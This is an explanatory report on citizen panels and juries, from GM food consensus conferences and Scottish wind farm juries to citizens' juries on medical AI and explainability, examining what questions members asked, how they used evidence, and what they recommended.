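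A panel of fourteen Australians, including a stockbroker and a tarot reader, also reported on genetically modified food in March 1999. Participedia's *Australian Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Food* (2015) lists ten subjects in their report, among them multinational corporations and alternatives to gene technology. The panel wanted companies to pay a substantial licence fee, partly to insure against the risks, according to newDemocracy, an Australian organisation that promotes citizen panels. A Senate committee noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Human medical research* (1999) that the panel also gave ethics a high priority.

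Twenty years later, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) held a conference on genome editing, a newer and more precise way of changing genes. BfR's *Revolution in the gene laboratory* (2020) lists a few of the questions that the conference's 20 members wanted to settle, such as whether the method is safe compared with conventional plant breeding and whether it would be ethical to alter human embryos to lower their risk of contracting HIV.

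### What the questions were about

The table sorts the questions on the PABE and Norwegian lists by main subject. It counts each numbered question once and leaves out the Norwegian sub-questions. The last column lists other panels that raised the subject in their questions or final reports.

| Type of question | Example | PABE, of 12 | Norway, of 30 | Other panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and need | Why do we need this technology? | 1 | 2 | Britain, Denmark |
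| Who benefits | Will higher production help the people who need it? | 1 | 4 | Britain, France, Denmark, Australia |
| What could go wrong, and who bears the risk | What could it mean for people with allergies? | 0 | 6 | Britain, France, Switzerland, Denmark, Australia, Germany |
| Alternatives | Is it safe compared with conventional breeding? | 0 | 0 | Australia, Germany |
| Evidence and uncertainty | Has anyone assessed the long-term effects? | 3 | 1 | Britain, France, Switzerland, Australia |
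| Control and liability | Who is responsible if it does harm? | 5 | 9 | Britain, France, Switzerland, Denmark, Australia |
| Information, labelling and choice | How should the label read? | 2 | 3 | Britain, France, Denmark, Australia |
| Ethical limits | How far may people manipulate life? | 0 | 2 | Britain, Switzerland, Australia, Germany |
| How the technology works and what products exist | How do scientists modify genes? | 0 | 3 | No clear example |

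Control and liability is the largest group in both lists, and it still accounts for about a third of the Norwegian list when the sub-questions are included. Another reader might sort some questions differently. The Norwegians' question about antibiotics, for example, covers both a risk and how to avoid it. But no reasonable sorting seems likely to make questions about how the technology works the largest group.

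The zero for risk in the PABE column is misleading, because participants did ask about particular dangers, such as whether people who ate soya bred to survive a weedkiller would also be eating the weedkiller. The researchers summarised these worries as the broader question of whether anyone had assessed the risks. Most of the Norwegian questions about risk are about what might happen, but few are about who it might happen to.

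Even so, people given a brief definition shared many concerns with people who had studied for two weekends. Citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms also asked who benefits and who decides, and the Australian jurors who considered medical AI wanted to know who chooses a product and who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. A document describing only the eye-screening machine's design and accuracy would leave most of these questions unanswered.

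### When panels wanted technical answers

The Norwegian panel first asked how genetic modification works, how precise it is, whether it is reversible and how it differs from traditional breeding. Members probably needed some of this information to follow the experts, since the subject was new to them, but several of the answers also affected their advice.

The panel learned that scientists could identify and isolate the gene they wanted quite precisely, but had little control over where it ended up in the DNA of the plant or animal that received it. The panel took this to mean that nobody could predict every unwanted effect. Laboratory technique also affected whether people could correct a mistake. The panel learned that no one could in practice remove the gene, so the only way to stop its effects was to destroy the organism and any offspring.

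Marker genes are the clearest case. When scientists insert a gene, they may add a second one for antibiotic resistance so that they can easily find the cells that have taken up the new material. The Norwegian panel asked whether this could produce more resistant bacteria and, if so, how to avoid it. Experts broadly agreed that it might speed up resistance, and other markers existed, so the panel said developers must not use antibiotic-resistance markers. The French panel made the same recommendation two years later.

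The French government decided to consider such plants case by case rather than adopt the ban. It judged the risk to be minor compared with the resistance caused by using antibiotics in medicine and animal feed. A panel could judge this argument only if it knew roughly how large each source of resistance was, as well as how marker genes work.

Other technical questions were requests for a comparison. A PABE participant asked how GMOs differ from a graft made in the garden, and the German panel wanted to compare genome editing with conventional breeding. Both wanted to know what was new about the technique, and the German panel also wanted to know whether it added to risks people already accept.

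The Australian jurors' question about what it means for an AI to "learn" could be equally practical. If the eye-screening model kept learning after a clinic installed it, earlier test results might no longer apply. If it changed only when the company issued an update, the clinic would know when to test it again. Jurors need to know how the model changes so they can decide what conditions to set, but they don't need the mathematics.

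### Why so few asked about alternatives

Neither the PABE list nor the Norwegian one contains a main question about other ways of achieving the same goal. Mirenowicz suggests that this is largely because of how organisers define the topic, and compares two Swiss conferences that the same public body organised.

The first panel, in 1998, was about electricity and society. Its members received information sheets on ways of generating electricity and possible criteria for choosing between them. They began their report with the goal of meeting long-term energy needs through sustainable development. They found that nuclear power and fossil fuels did not meet this goal, and then looked for ways, including more research funding, to favour renewable energy despite its higher cost.

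The second conference, in 1999, was about genetic engineering and food. Its members received sheets on subjects such as health, law and where modified ingredients turn up in shops. Mirenowicz finds that they treated GMOs as an accomplished fact and tried to work out how best to manage them, without comparing them with other ways of producing food. The French panel, which had a different organiser but a similar topic, did not make that comparison either and never weighed up organic farming. Mirenowicz points out that electricity is a product that can be made in many ways, whereas genetic engineering is one technique. A conference on food production and society would have been the equivalent of the first one.

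Because the two conferences covered different subjects, they cannot show how much the wording alone mattered. Mirenowicz also says that thirty years of argument about nuclear power had produced well-developed alternatives, while the opponents of GMOs who spoke to the French and Swiss panels concentrated on what was wrong with GMOs. The Australian panel's topic was also gene technology in food, yet it gave alternatives their own heading. A narrow topic seems to make a panel less likely to compare a technology with its alternatives, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

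Critics object to organisers framing the issue partly because a question about one technology may not prompt panel members to consider alternatives. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* explains that the board wanted its 1995 panel to consider whether Denmark should allow the treatment. Members could answer no, but the question didn't prompt them to ask what else might help the same patients. "Should clinics use this eye-screening machine?" has the same weakness, whereas "How should people with diabetes in remote towns get their eyes checked?" brings in visiting specialists and cheaper travel from the start.

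### What people don't think to ask

A list of questions shows what people look for but not which information would improve their judgement, and they may not know that the most useful facts exist. None of the Norwegian panel's 30 main questions was about how likely a particular harm is or how many people it would affect, although the argument over marker genes depended on the size of the risk. Similarly, a juror who asks only who pays when the eye-screening machine misses a case still needs to know how often it misses one.

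Changes of mind are not much better as evidence. Deanna Brostoff, a caterer on the British panel, told Watts that she would once have opposed plant biotechnology because she was "always against tampering", but could now see the benefits. She had learned a lot, but her first opinion might still have been sounder. The BfR surveyed its panel before and after the German conference to find out whether intensive discussion changes attitudes. To test whether particular information improves judgement, researchers would have to give it to only some people, then check who understood the facts and used them correctly.

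## How panel members used the information they were given

Few studies of citizen panels have tested information in that way. Researchers have more often asked members whether they understood the material, studied how they argued, or recorded their opinions at several points to see whether they changed. These methods can show that members used information, but are worse at showing whether they used it well.

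### Who reads the brochure

World Wide Views on Global Warming took place in 38 countries on 26 September 2009, with about 100 citizens at each of 44 sessions. The Danish Board of Technology started the project to tell politicians at that year's UN climate summit in Copenhagen what informed citizens thought. *The Role of Information in Public Participation* (Gudowsky and Bechtold, 2013) examines the Austrian session, which had 96 participants.

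The organisers sent everyone a brochure of about 40 pages beforehand. A scientific advisory board had reviewed it, and focus groups in four countries had tested it. The organisers also showed a short video before each of the four main discussion rounds, in case some people hadn't read the brochure. Two staff members answered questions, but could use only facts from the material.

In a survey straight after the event, 87% of respondents said they had read the brochure and 97% said they had understood it. Of the 17 facilitators who led the table discussions, only seven thought that most participants had read the brochure, and eight thought they had read it to some extent. Three quarters of the facilitators thought participants understood the information. One recalled that some people were very well briefed and others had read nothing.

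This gap doesn't prove that participants exaggerated, since they were describing themselves while the facilitators were giving an impression of a group. Only 46 of the 96 participants returned the survey. Since 87% of 46 is 40 people, between 40 and 90 participants could have read the brochure, depending on the 50 who didn't reply. People who return a questionnaire are probably more likely to read a brochure, so the share of readers among all 96 was probably lower than 87%.

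People's reports of their own understanding are even less reliable, because someone who has misread a passage usually doesn't know it. Gudowsky and Bechtold did not test participants' knowledge, and they acknowledge not knowing whether participants learned as much as they claimed. In the questionnaires that participants brought to the event, 54% said they felt well informed about global warming, and two months after it 88% did. But when the organisers asked participants during the first discussion how much they had known before taking part, only 38% said they had known a lot.

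Gudowsky and Bechtold consider it an important aim in itself for citizens to feel qualified to answer the questions. Confidence may well help quiet people speak, but a panel that is confident and wrong about the model's error rate is worse off than one that is unsure and asks for the rate again.

Feeling informed made little difference to people's answers. In a street survey of 105 people in Vienna, only 19% said they knew a lot about climate change, yet 88% thought a climate agreement was very urgent, compared with 99% of the participants. The street survey took place around the time of the summit, when newspapers were covering climate change heavily, so the two groups had learned about it under different conditions. But when nearly everyone already agrees, even an excellent brochure can change few opinions.

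What panel members say during deliberation is better evidence of how they used the information. One Austrian facilitator reported that the arguments participants took from the material were correct. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations*, which compares online and in-person juries, quotes members who used the experts' statistics. One argued that cost made the choice easy, since 2% were at high risk and 98% were at low risk.

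### Conflicting evidence about wind farms

Transcripts from three citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms show how members argued. The juries were nearly identical, and researchers ran them between October 2013 and February 2014 (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021, *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*). Coldstream had no wind farm nearby, Helensburgh had a proposal for a small one, and Aberfeldy had a large one within 10 kilometres. In all, 47 people took part to the end.

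Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, to choose principles for decisions about wind farms in Scotland. A board that included supporters and opponents of wind farms oversaw the project. On the first Saturday, an academic gave an introduction to energy and climate change, and then two pairs of witnesses argued for and against wind power and wind farms. After each session, the jurors agreed on questions in small groups and put them to the witnesses. They took home a handbook and later received written answers to the questions there had been no time for. On the second Saturday, the jurors drafted their principles and voted on them, with no witnesses present.

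All three juries asked who benefits, who decides and what harm wind farms do, and they also asked about other sources of energy. Some of their later questions showed clear frustration that the witnesses contradicted one another.

Researchers from the project then studied transcripts of two small groups in each town from the second Saturday. They found that jurors treated evidence differently depending on the subject. On health and the environment, jurors mostly wanted an authority to settle the matter. They repeatedly asked for "clear" and unbiased information, but did not discuss what would make information unbiased. When one Aberfeldy group tried to work out whether turbines harm the health of people living nearby, they got as far as "hearsay" and "not proven", a verdict that Scottish criminal courts could give.

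Jurors were much more willing to argue about money. A Helensburgh group wanted to know what a wind farm cost, including the land, and who was paying. Members suggested itemised electricity bills, so households could compare what wind power cost them with what it saved. In Aberfeldy, a juror objected that one landowner could collect rent for a wind farm that changed everyone's view, and the group later discussed how the wind farm might affect tourism. Several jurors distrusted the statistics they had heard, even though a staff member assured one group that all the figures had sources.

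The researchers consider the appeals to authority a weak form of reasoning, because jurors accepted or rejected the science without examining it. That seems a little harsh. People can't tell from everyday experience whether turbines damage health, and "not proven" may have been a fair summary of what the jurors had heard. Witnesses against wind farms had spoken about harm to health and wildlife, but the witnesses in favour had presented no evidence about it. The handbook had some material on noise and health but none on environmental effects. The researchers accept that jurors may have relied on authority because they had very little to test these claims with.

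A panel on medical AI could easily end up in the same position. Suppose one witness says the eye-screening machine works badly for some ethnic groups, and the next talks only about waiting lists. The jurors can discuss waiting lists from their own experience, but they can only believe or disbelieve the claim about ethnic groups. To judge that claim, they would need someone to tell them which groups the studies included, how many people were in each, and what the error rates were.

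Jurors could reason well about technical evidence when they connected it to something familiar. A Coldstream group noticed that a wind farm might stand for 25 years and that computers had changed enormously over a similar period. They concluded that current efficiency figures might not be a good guide to the future, and suggested setting clear targets to measure the technology against.

The transcript study has limits. The researchers interpreted the discussions of six small groups and did not count how often each kind of argument occurred. They also found exceptions, such as a few Coldstream jurors who questioned the evidence on climate change much more readily than the rest of their group. Nobody transcribed the first Saturday, so the study can't show how hard the jurors pressed the witnesses on health while they had the chance.

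### Looking beyond the organisers' material

According to Thompson and colleagues, 88% of the Scottish jurors looked for more information between the two Saturdays, using the handbook, the witnesses' written answers, friends and family, and the internet. The handbook and written answers came from the organisers, so we can't tell from this figure how many jurors looked elsewhere.

Some panels give their members good reason to look for information elsewhere. The US National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 considered technologies that might enhance human abilities, such as combinations of nanotechnology and cognitive science. Eighty-six people in six cities took part, and 74 finished. They met in person on two weekends and questioned experts in nine online sessions in between, using software that resembled a chat room. Only some members could type at any one time, while the rest watched.

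Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, studied the 14 participants in Madison, Wisconsin. Most were very critical of the online sessions, which they found chaotic and said had not dealt with some of their key questions. In the 13 interviews the researchers could analyse, every participant said they had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings, but only five said the same of the online sessions. The interviewers had also run the face-to-face meetings, so participants may have been polite about those. The Madison group was also better educated than the groups in other cities, and perhaps more willing to criticise.

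*Information beyond the forum* uses interviews and observation from the same event to examine how and why participants looked for their own information. The organisers had compiled the background material and recruited the experts, but they could not control everything participants used to make sense of the technology. The paper recommends that organisers plan for outside searches when they design a panel. Participants probably searched partly because their questions went unanswered, since someone who had sat through a two-hour session without getting an answer could look it up.

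An earlier online forum shows more clearly what people do with information they find themselves. In the summer of 2002, 549 people in 25 groups spent two weeks discussing how to rebuild the World Trade Center site in New York. The organisers supplied preliminary plans and background papers, and participants could also post links to other websites. *Is Information Good for Deliberation?* (Polletta, Chen and Anderson, 2009) examined every link and the replies to it.

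Panel members posted links in only 249 of 9,031 messages. About 43% of the links pointed to a design idea or answered somebody's question, another 33% offered background without taking a side, and only 16% supported or criticised a position. Other members agreed with, disputed or asked about the content of 31% of the links, compared with 23% of opinions that came with a reason but no link.

Panels with a narrow brief, like those on genetically modified food, seldom considered alternatives. The New York example is encouraging for such panels because participants there found alternatives themselves. One man who disliked the official plans posted a link to an architectural firm's rival plan. In the eleven replies, people suggested changes and debated how much commercial space the area needed.

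But a picture of a building makes an alternative easy to grasp, and people can say whether they like it without any expertise. The alternatives to an eye-screening machine are harder to find and compare. Even in New York, participants used what they found to add options but not to choose between them. A panel eventually has to choose, so it needs comparable figures on each option, which its members are unlikely to find on their own.

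Searching also had drawbacks. Men's odds of posting at least one link were more than twice women's, and active facilitators did not narrow the gap. Participants posted ten links to a site whose address made it look like a local news outlet, but it was the personal website of a participant who badly wanted the twin towers rebuilt. In a debate about AI, a supplier's web page might similarly look like an independent review. Panel members today can also ask a chatbot, which may answer without showing its sources.

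World Wide Views avoided such problems by allowing no additional written information during the discussions. Everyone had the same material, but participants depended on whatever the organisers had thought to include. It might be better to let members bring in what they find, have staff establish who produced it, and then share it with the whole panel.

### Whether information or discussion changes minds

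Organisers with only a few days must divide their time between hearing evidence and discussing it. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, tried to find out which of the two changes people's minds. They studied a jury in Queensland, Australia, that considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough 30-kilometre road through coastal rainforest. According to Participedia, in January 2000 the organisers picked the 12 jurors at random from 2,000 people who had answered a letter.

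Over four days, the jurors visited the road, questioned technical and community witnesses, discussed what they had learned and wrote a report. They completed surveys at the start, after the information phase and at the end. Their attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion.

As Thompson and colleagues explain, Goodin and Niemeyer do not attribute this to the information phase coming first and lasting three times as long as the discussion. They point out that the changes were not proportional to the time spent and did not all go in one direction. They think much of deliberation happens in people's heads. Jurors who know they will soon have to defend a view in front of others start to test it while still listening to the witnesses.

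*Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) reports that campaigners on both sides had relied for years on powerful symbols. Environmentalists warned that soil washing off the road would damage coral reefs, and the road's supporters spoke of isolated residents' right of access. Niemeyer and Blamey found that as the jurors discounted such arguments, their preferences moved much closer together. This finding is useful because it suggests why opinions moved, and most people would consider the reason a good one.

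The earlier result came from 12 people considering one road, so it needed repeating, and the Scottish juries made that possible. Jurors filled in questionnaires at the start and end of each Saturday. Thompson and colleagues used some of the answers to score jurors' support for wind power from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive). The table gives the average scores.

| Jury | Start of first Saturday | After the witnesses | Start of second Saturday | After discussion |
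|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 people) | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh (14) | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy (18) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| All 47 | 2.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

Across all 47 jurors, about four fifths of the fall in support happened on the first Saturday, which agrees with the Australian result. But the 14 people in Helensburgh account for about two thirds of that day's fall. In Aberfeldy, where people already lived near turbines, the change on the first day was small enough to be due to chance.

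The Helensburgh jury was unusual because most of the people who failed to turn up were moderate supporters of wind energy, according to the recruitment company. Only one juror was consistently in favour, and reported feeling like "the only one" throughout. It is hard to know how much of the fall in Helensburgh was due to the witnesses and how much to the mix of jurors.

The statistical evidence also depends on whether the 47 jurors are treated as independent. If they are, the first day's fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. But jurors in the same town listened to each other and heard the same witnesses, so their answers are related. When Thompson and colleagues allowed for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, as did the falls on their two other measures, on local wind farms and planning. Three towns are too few to settle whether the falls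 were due to chance.

The verdict of one such jury is not a reliable guide to what the country would think if it were well informed. The three juries had the same question, handbook and facilitators, and nearly the same witnesses, but reached very different results. A health service that wants advice on an AI system for national use would do better to hold several small panels in different places than to rely on one, and should check that each includes people who initially disagree.

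The scores also don't show whether opinions improved. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the jurors became more sceptical because they found the subject more complicated than expected. That scepticism may have been justified, or the jurors may have given too much weight to health claims that no witness had answered.

The effects of information and discussion are hard to separate when a jury gets both. The Scottish jurors also talked on the first Saturday, while agreeing on their questions and over lunch. Thompson and colleagues conclude that no single phase should get too much credit.

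A comparison group helps to separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion. *Does talking matter?* reports on a citizens' assembly in Ireland whose organisers gave the same information to people who did not join the discussions. The researchers measured opinions before and after, and found evidence that deliberation itself had an effect. This was a quasi-experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the design suits the question better than comparing opinions from one day to the next.

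The Irish result is compatible with the Australian one. People who only receive an information pack probably don't expect to defend their opinions to strangers, so they miss both the discussion and the reason to prepare for it. If so, when a council puts its panel's briefing material online, other residents probably won't benefit as much from it as the panel did.

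## Citizens' juries and assemblies on AI

The jurors who considered the Bloomfield Track could visit the road before they decided its future, but panels on AI rarely see what they are judging. Some organisers have invented a system and told members how well it works, while others have described real products or taught members about AI in general. This choice limits what a panel can conclude. Two British juries from 2019 are a good place to start because they voted on invented systems and researchers published the results in detail.

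### Three invented systems in four settings

In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. A patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned the juries with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), the regulator wanted the results for its guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions to the people affected.

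The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and chose 36 of the 451 applicants to resemble the population of England. They also tried to match the spread of opinion in a national survey about automated decisions, so that enthusiasts would not be over-represented. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation whose staff led the discussions, incorrectly lists the recruitment as random. Each juror received £500, plus £25 for expenses.

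On the first two days, one expert explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, another explained the law, a third argued for accuracy and a fourth for explanations. The jurors then considered four settings: the health service diagnosing strokes, the health service matching donated kidneys to patients, a company shortlisting job applicants, and a police force deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them.

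In every setting, the organisation could choose one of three systems. System A was an expert system, which follows rules written by people. System B was a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees. System C used deep learning, which relies on large neural networks.

| System | Accuracy | Wrong decisions per 100 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75%, worse than human experts | 25 | Full: people can trace the reasoning from start to end |
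| B | 85%, about as good as human experts | 15 | Partial: people know which factors matter, but not how |
| C | 95%, better than human experts | 5 | None |

The next table shows how all 36 jurors voted, as reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). The last column comes from a separate question about how important it is for the person affected to get an explanation.

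| Setting | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

The same people voted in all four settings, so a different mix of jurors can't explain why the results differ. The two cities also voted alike, except on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split equally between the three systems and 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B.

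Some jurors voted for C even though they valued explanations. Thirteen thought it was important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one, so at least ten gave up an explanation in exchange for fewer mistakes. In criminal justice, 15 jurors made the opposite choice, accepting 25 wrong decisions in every 100 instead of five in order to get explanations.

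### Why the setting mattered

In the medical settings, jurors mostly cared about accuracy. They thought an accurate system would save stroke patients' lives and waste fewer kidneys. One Coventry group compared the transplant patient to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know what order the balls came up in. Jurors also doubted that an explanation would be much use to patients, who can't change the medical facts behind the decision.

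A rejected job applicant can use an explanation, for example to apply again with better qualifications. Jurors weren't convinced that a vacancy had a single best candidate, so "95% accurate" impressed them less. They argued most passionately about criminal justice. Several doubted that software could judge whether someone would reoffend, and they thought a full explanation would help offenders change, let people challenge the decision and reveal bias in police data. Others pointed out that police officers are biased too, and that a machine might correct this.

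The votes suggest that jurors decided whether to give up explanations by asking whether there was a right answer to find and whether the person affected could use the reasons. Urgency and high stakes explain the votes less well. Jurors thought speed was less critical for kidneys than for strokes, yet slightly more of them chose C for kidneys. A prosecution can damage someone's life, but it was the setting in which jurors most wanted explanations.

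The jurors also compared AI with current human practice. The ICO reports that only one juror wanted AI decisions explained in contexts where a human would not normally explain them, and that nobody wanted explanations in every context. This modest standard could preserve bad habits. If an office has never given reasons for refusing a benefit, its software would not have to give any either. At one of the ICO's later discussions with industry, some participants argued for a higher standard for AI, because people often give self-serving explanations that don't describe how they really decided.

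The choice of witnesses may have affected the comparison. In the medical settings, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after a stroke. In the other two settings, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system, but not from any rejected applicants or offenders. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but nobody can tell from the votes how much it mattered.

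### A trade-off built into the question

The jurors could not choose a system that was both highly accurate and easy to explain, because the organisers hadn't offered one. Some experts consider the choice between accuracy and explainability a false one. Van der Veer and colleagues agree that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones, so a hospital could then choose a model it can explain without losing much accuracy. They picked the accuracy figures to give jurors clear and consistent options, not to match the performance of real systems.

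The ICO's discussions with industry also cast doubt on the trade-off between explanation and accuracy. Participants in a meeting of senior executives thought that organisations sometimes blamed technical difficulty when the real obstacle was the cost of providing explanations. Cost is a legitimate consideration, and several jurors raised it, but a panel will answer differently if it believes that explanations make a model less accurate than if it knows that they are expensive to provide.

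The ICO concedes that the design may have favoured accuracy in other ways. The organisers arguably overemphasised the accuracy figures and left out information about robustness, or how well a system copes when conditions change. The questions may also have encouraged jurors to imagine themselves among the 95 people who get a correct decision rather than the five who don't. A stroke patient wrongly sent home might care more about the reasons for the decision.

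A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistake a model makes. Missing a stroke is different from suspecting one in a healthy patient, and prosecuting someone who would have reformed is different from sparing someone who reoffends. The eye-screening machine's two figures, 87% and 91%, at least separate missed cases from false alarms.

The votes show that most of these jurors would have given up explanations to cut mistakes from 25 in every 100 to five, if a hospital really had to make that choice. But they never considered smaller reductions. Someone who would give up explanations to avoid 20 mistakes in every 100 might not do so to avoid two, and the votes can't show where people would change their minds.

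Even so, the result is useful because it shows how much a preference for explanations depends on the accuracy people must give up for them. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred AI that could explain itself, but the doctors weren't asked to accept more mistakes in return. The doctors and jurors might want the same thing, even though only the jurors had to weigh it against accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues argue against a right to explanations that applies regardless of circumstances. That seems reasonable where explanations do reduce accuracy, but a hospital that relied on these juries to justify an unexplained system would first have to show that no explainable one performed as well on the same patients.

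### Explanations for patients and evidence for jurors

The juries considered what an organisation should tell a patient, an applicant or an offender about their own case, not what citizens need to know before they approve a system. Thirty-three jurors were content for kidney patients to receive almost no explanation, but the jurors themselves had five days of evidence, including an accuracy figure for each system. Their votes therefore don't prove that the public doesn't want information about medical AI.

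If anything, people who give up explanations need better evidence that the system works, because they have one fewer way to catch its mistakes. The ICO similarly suggests that a person who doesn't want the reasons for a decision may still want to know how someone checked that the system was safe. In the invented settings, jurors had to take that on trust. Nobody had actually measured the 95%, so jurors couldn't ask who had measured it or on which patients.

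Some jurors raised such matters anyway. A Coventry group asked who would be responsible if system C got a diagnosis wrong and the patient died. A Manchester group objected that nobody could question the system and so nobody could improve it. A Coventry juror worried that the data behind kidney matching would favour people who were already well, since patients have to be fairly healthy to get a transplant.

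At least one juror seems to have misread the evidence. In the criminal justice setting, a Manchester juror favoured system A because its accuracy was "the same as a human, but quicker", although van der Veer and colleagues describe A as less accurate than human experts. The juror may have been thinking of an ordinary police officer. Either way, "as good as a human" is too vague for a briefing paper unless the paper specifies what kind of human.

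The ICO asked jurors what, besides explanations, would build confidence in AI decisions, and 40% of their suggestions were about education or public awareness. Jurors wanted people to know how the systems work, what their main benefits are and which common beliefs about them are wrong. The ICO did not ask what an explanation should contain or when someone should receive it.

### What later panels learned about real systems

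The Australian jury of 2023 had much more to go on. Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024), in *Supplementary methods and results*, reproduce the booklet that jurors received, which describes three real systems in addition to the eye-screening machine:

- Sybil, from researchers in Massachusetts, estimates from a single chest scan whether someone will develop lung cancer within six years.
- Canary is a free phone app that listens to 20 seconds of speech and gives a score for the risk of a mental health condition.
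- CogStack searches medical records for signs of dementia that doctors have not diagnosed. At the time, an Australian team was using it to estimate the number of cases in an area and not to screen individual patients.

The booklet covers each system in the same order: the health problem, what the system does, how it might change Australian health care, what is promising and what might be a problem. This makes the cases easy to compare in most respects, but only the eye-screening machine comes with accuracy figures. For Canary, jurors learned that the company considered its app more accurate than existing methods, but they were given no figure to check. They also learned that nobody had shown that the app met Australia's standards for digital mental health services.

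The jurors' question was about AI for detecting disease in general, and they didn't decide whether Australia should use any of the four systems they had read about. The lead facilitator then helped them write even broader recommendations. Carter and colleagues point out that jurors might have reached different judgements if they had read about different systems.

Ireland's jury considered whether the country should use more AI in health care. IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, ran it from September to December 2024. Saintraint (2025) reports in *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* that 24 jurors heard from experts in health care, ethics, technology and patient advocacy over six online sessions, then spent a weekend together in Dublin. Saintraint mentions preparatory materials but no particular product.

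The Swiss assembly of November 2025 had an even broader task. The organisers asked its 40 members for proposals on AI in society and did not ask them to judge a particular system, so the members did not need to know an error rate. A professor from EPFL, the technical university that organised the assembly, explained how AI developed, how it works, and how much data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of parliament spoke about regulation and Switzerland's control over its own technology.

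The Brussels jury did consider a specific system, the imaginary one for sharing out electricity. Pop Stefanija and Heyman explain that there was no dataset, no model and no plan to use it. Members heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, took home a folder of reading, and wrote short stories about a future with the system. The organisers illustrated the stories with an image generator.

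### Questions that nobody could answer

Jurors in Brussels repeatedly asked how the system would work, what data it would use and how it would reach its decisions. Citizens should ask these questions about a proposed system, but the researchers had no definite answers. In one exercise, jurors had to decide which of two fictional households should get power first, with few details about either. They talked about solidarity and vulnerability, and came to suspect that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system to resolve.

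The organisers also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should share out electricity at all. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Pop Stefanija and Heyman accept the criticism and explain that they had little room for that debate in a research project about AI. Jurors who can't consider doing without a system can't compare it with the alternatives, so this jury would fail one part of the test for meaningful deliberation, however good its folder was.

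Attendance was also a problem. Of the 20 people the organisers selected, 14 came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the third. Pop Stefanija and Heyman attribute the decline to the time and effort involved. Unanswered questions might have contributed, but there is no direct evidence of that.

The Australian jurors had real systems to ask about. Some asked whether they could watch a diagnostic system in use or hear from someone who had experienced AI directly. They also asked whether anyone should accept developers' claims without rigorous appraisal, who could take a product off the market, and how approval would work for systems that need constant upgrades. One juror noted that people replace their phones about every three years.

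The organisers had allowed plenty of time for writing questions, and received a number that Carter and colleagues call "overwhelming" for both the researchers and the experts. Next time they plan to show the experts' videos to the whole jury, give small groups a short time to pick their most pressing questions, and then put these to the expert live. That would be easier to manage, but a question that takes research, such as how a system performs for a particular ethnic group, may still need a written answer later.

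### What the panels asked for

None of the four later panels called for a ban. The Australian jury wanted all Australians to have access to medical AI. The Irish jury supported the early use of low-risk tools that people monitor, according to LBC's *Citizens’ jury calls for statutory regulator to oversee use of AI in healthcare*. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury believed AI should always work alongside humans. Members of the Swiss assembly did not want AI in every part of life, but on average they left with a more favourable view of it than they had when they arrived. The EPFL AI Center found this in a survey of 39 of the 40 members, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show why their views changed.

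Three of the panels asked for new institutions. The Australians' first recommendation was a national charter for AI in health care, with an independent board to manage it. The Irish jury wanted a regulator with legal powers and a national strategy by 2026. The Swiss members proposed a federal office for AI and an independent body to audit AI users and providers.

One explanation is that citizens who can't check a product themselves want someone who can. The Australian jury's reasons support this, because it wanted independent researchers to confirm developers' claims and a board chair with no ties to investors or the health system. The broad questions probably contributed too, since people advising a whole country about AI will naturally think of laws and regulators. If they were advising one hospital about one machine, they might ask for a trial and a second opinion instead.

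The panels' voting rules affect how much weight their demands deserve. Each Australian recommendation needed 24 supporters, and 13 of the 15 were unanimous. The Irish jurors rated each recommendation on a five-point scale from "love it" to "loathe it", and it passed if at least 80% of jurors loved it, liked it or could live with it. All 25 recommendations met that threshold, but a proposal could pass even if most jurors only tolerated it.

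Sponsors may have had some influence too. One Swiss proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL among the possible recipients.

### The disclosure they recommended

The Australian jury gave the most detailed advice on disclosure. It recommended that anyone seeking approval for an AI system be required to tell the regulator what the system is for, how well it works, what data the developers trained it on, and what flaws and limitations it has. The jury also called for compulsory reporting of bad outcomes, misuse, performance and benefits after approval. It said research on the system should reflect real clinical practice, use Australian data where possible, and go through independent review.

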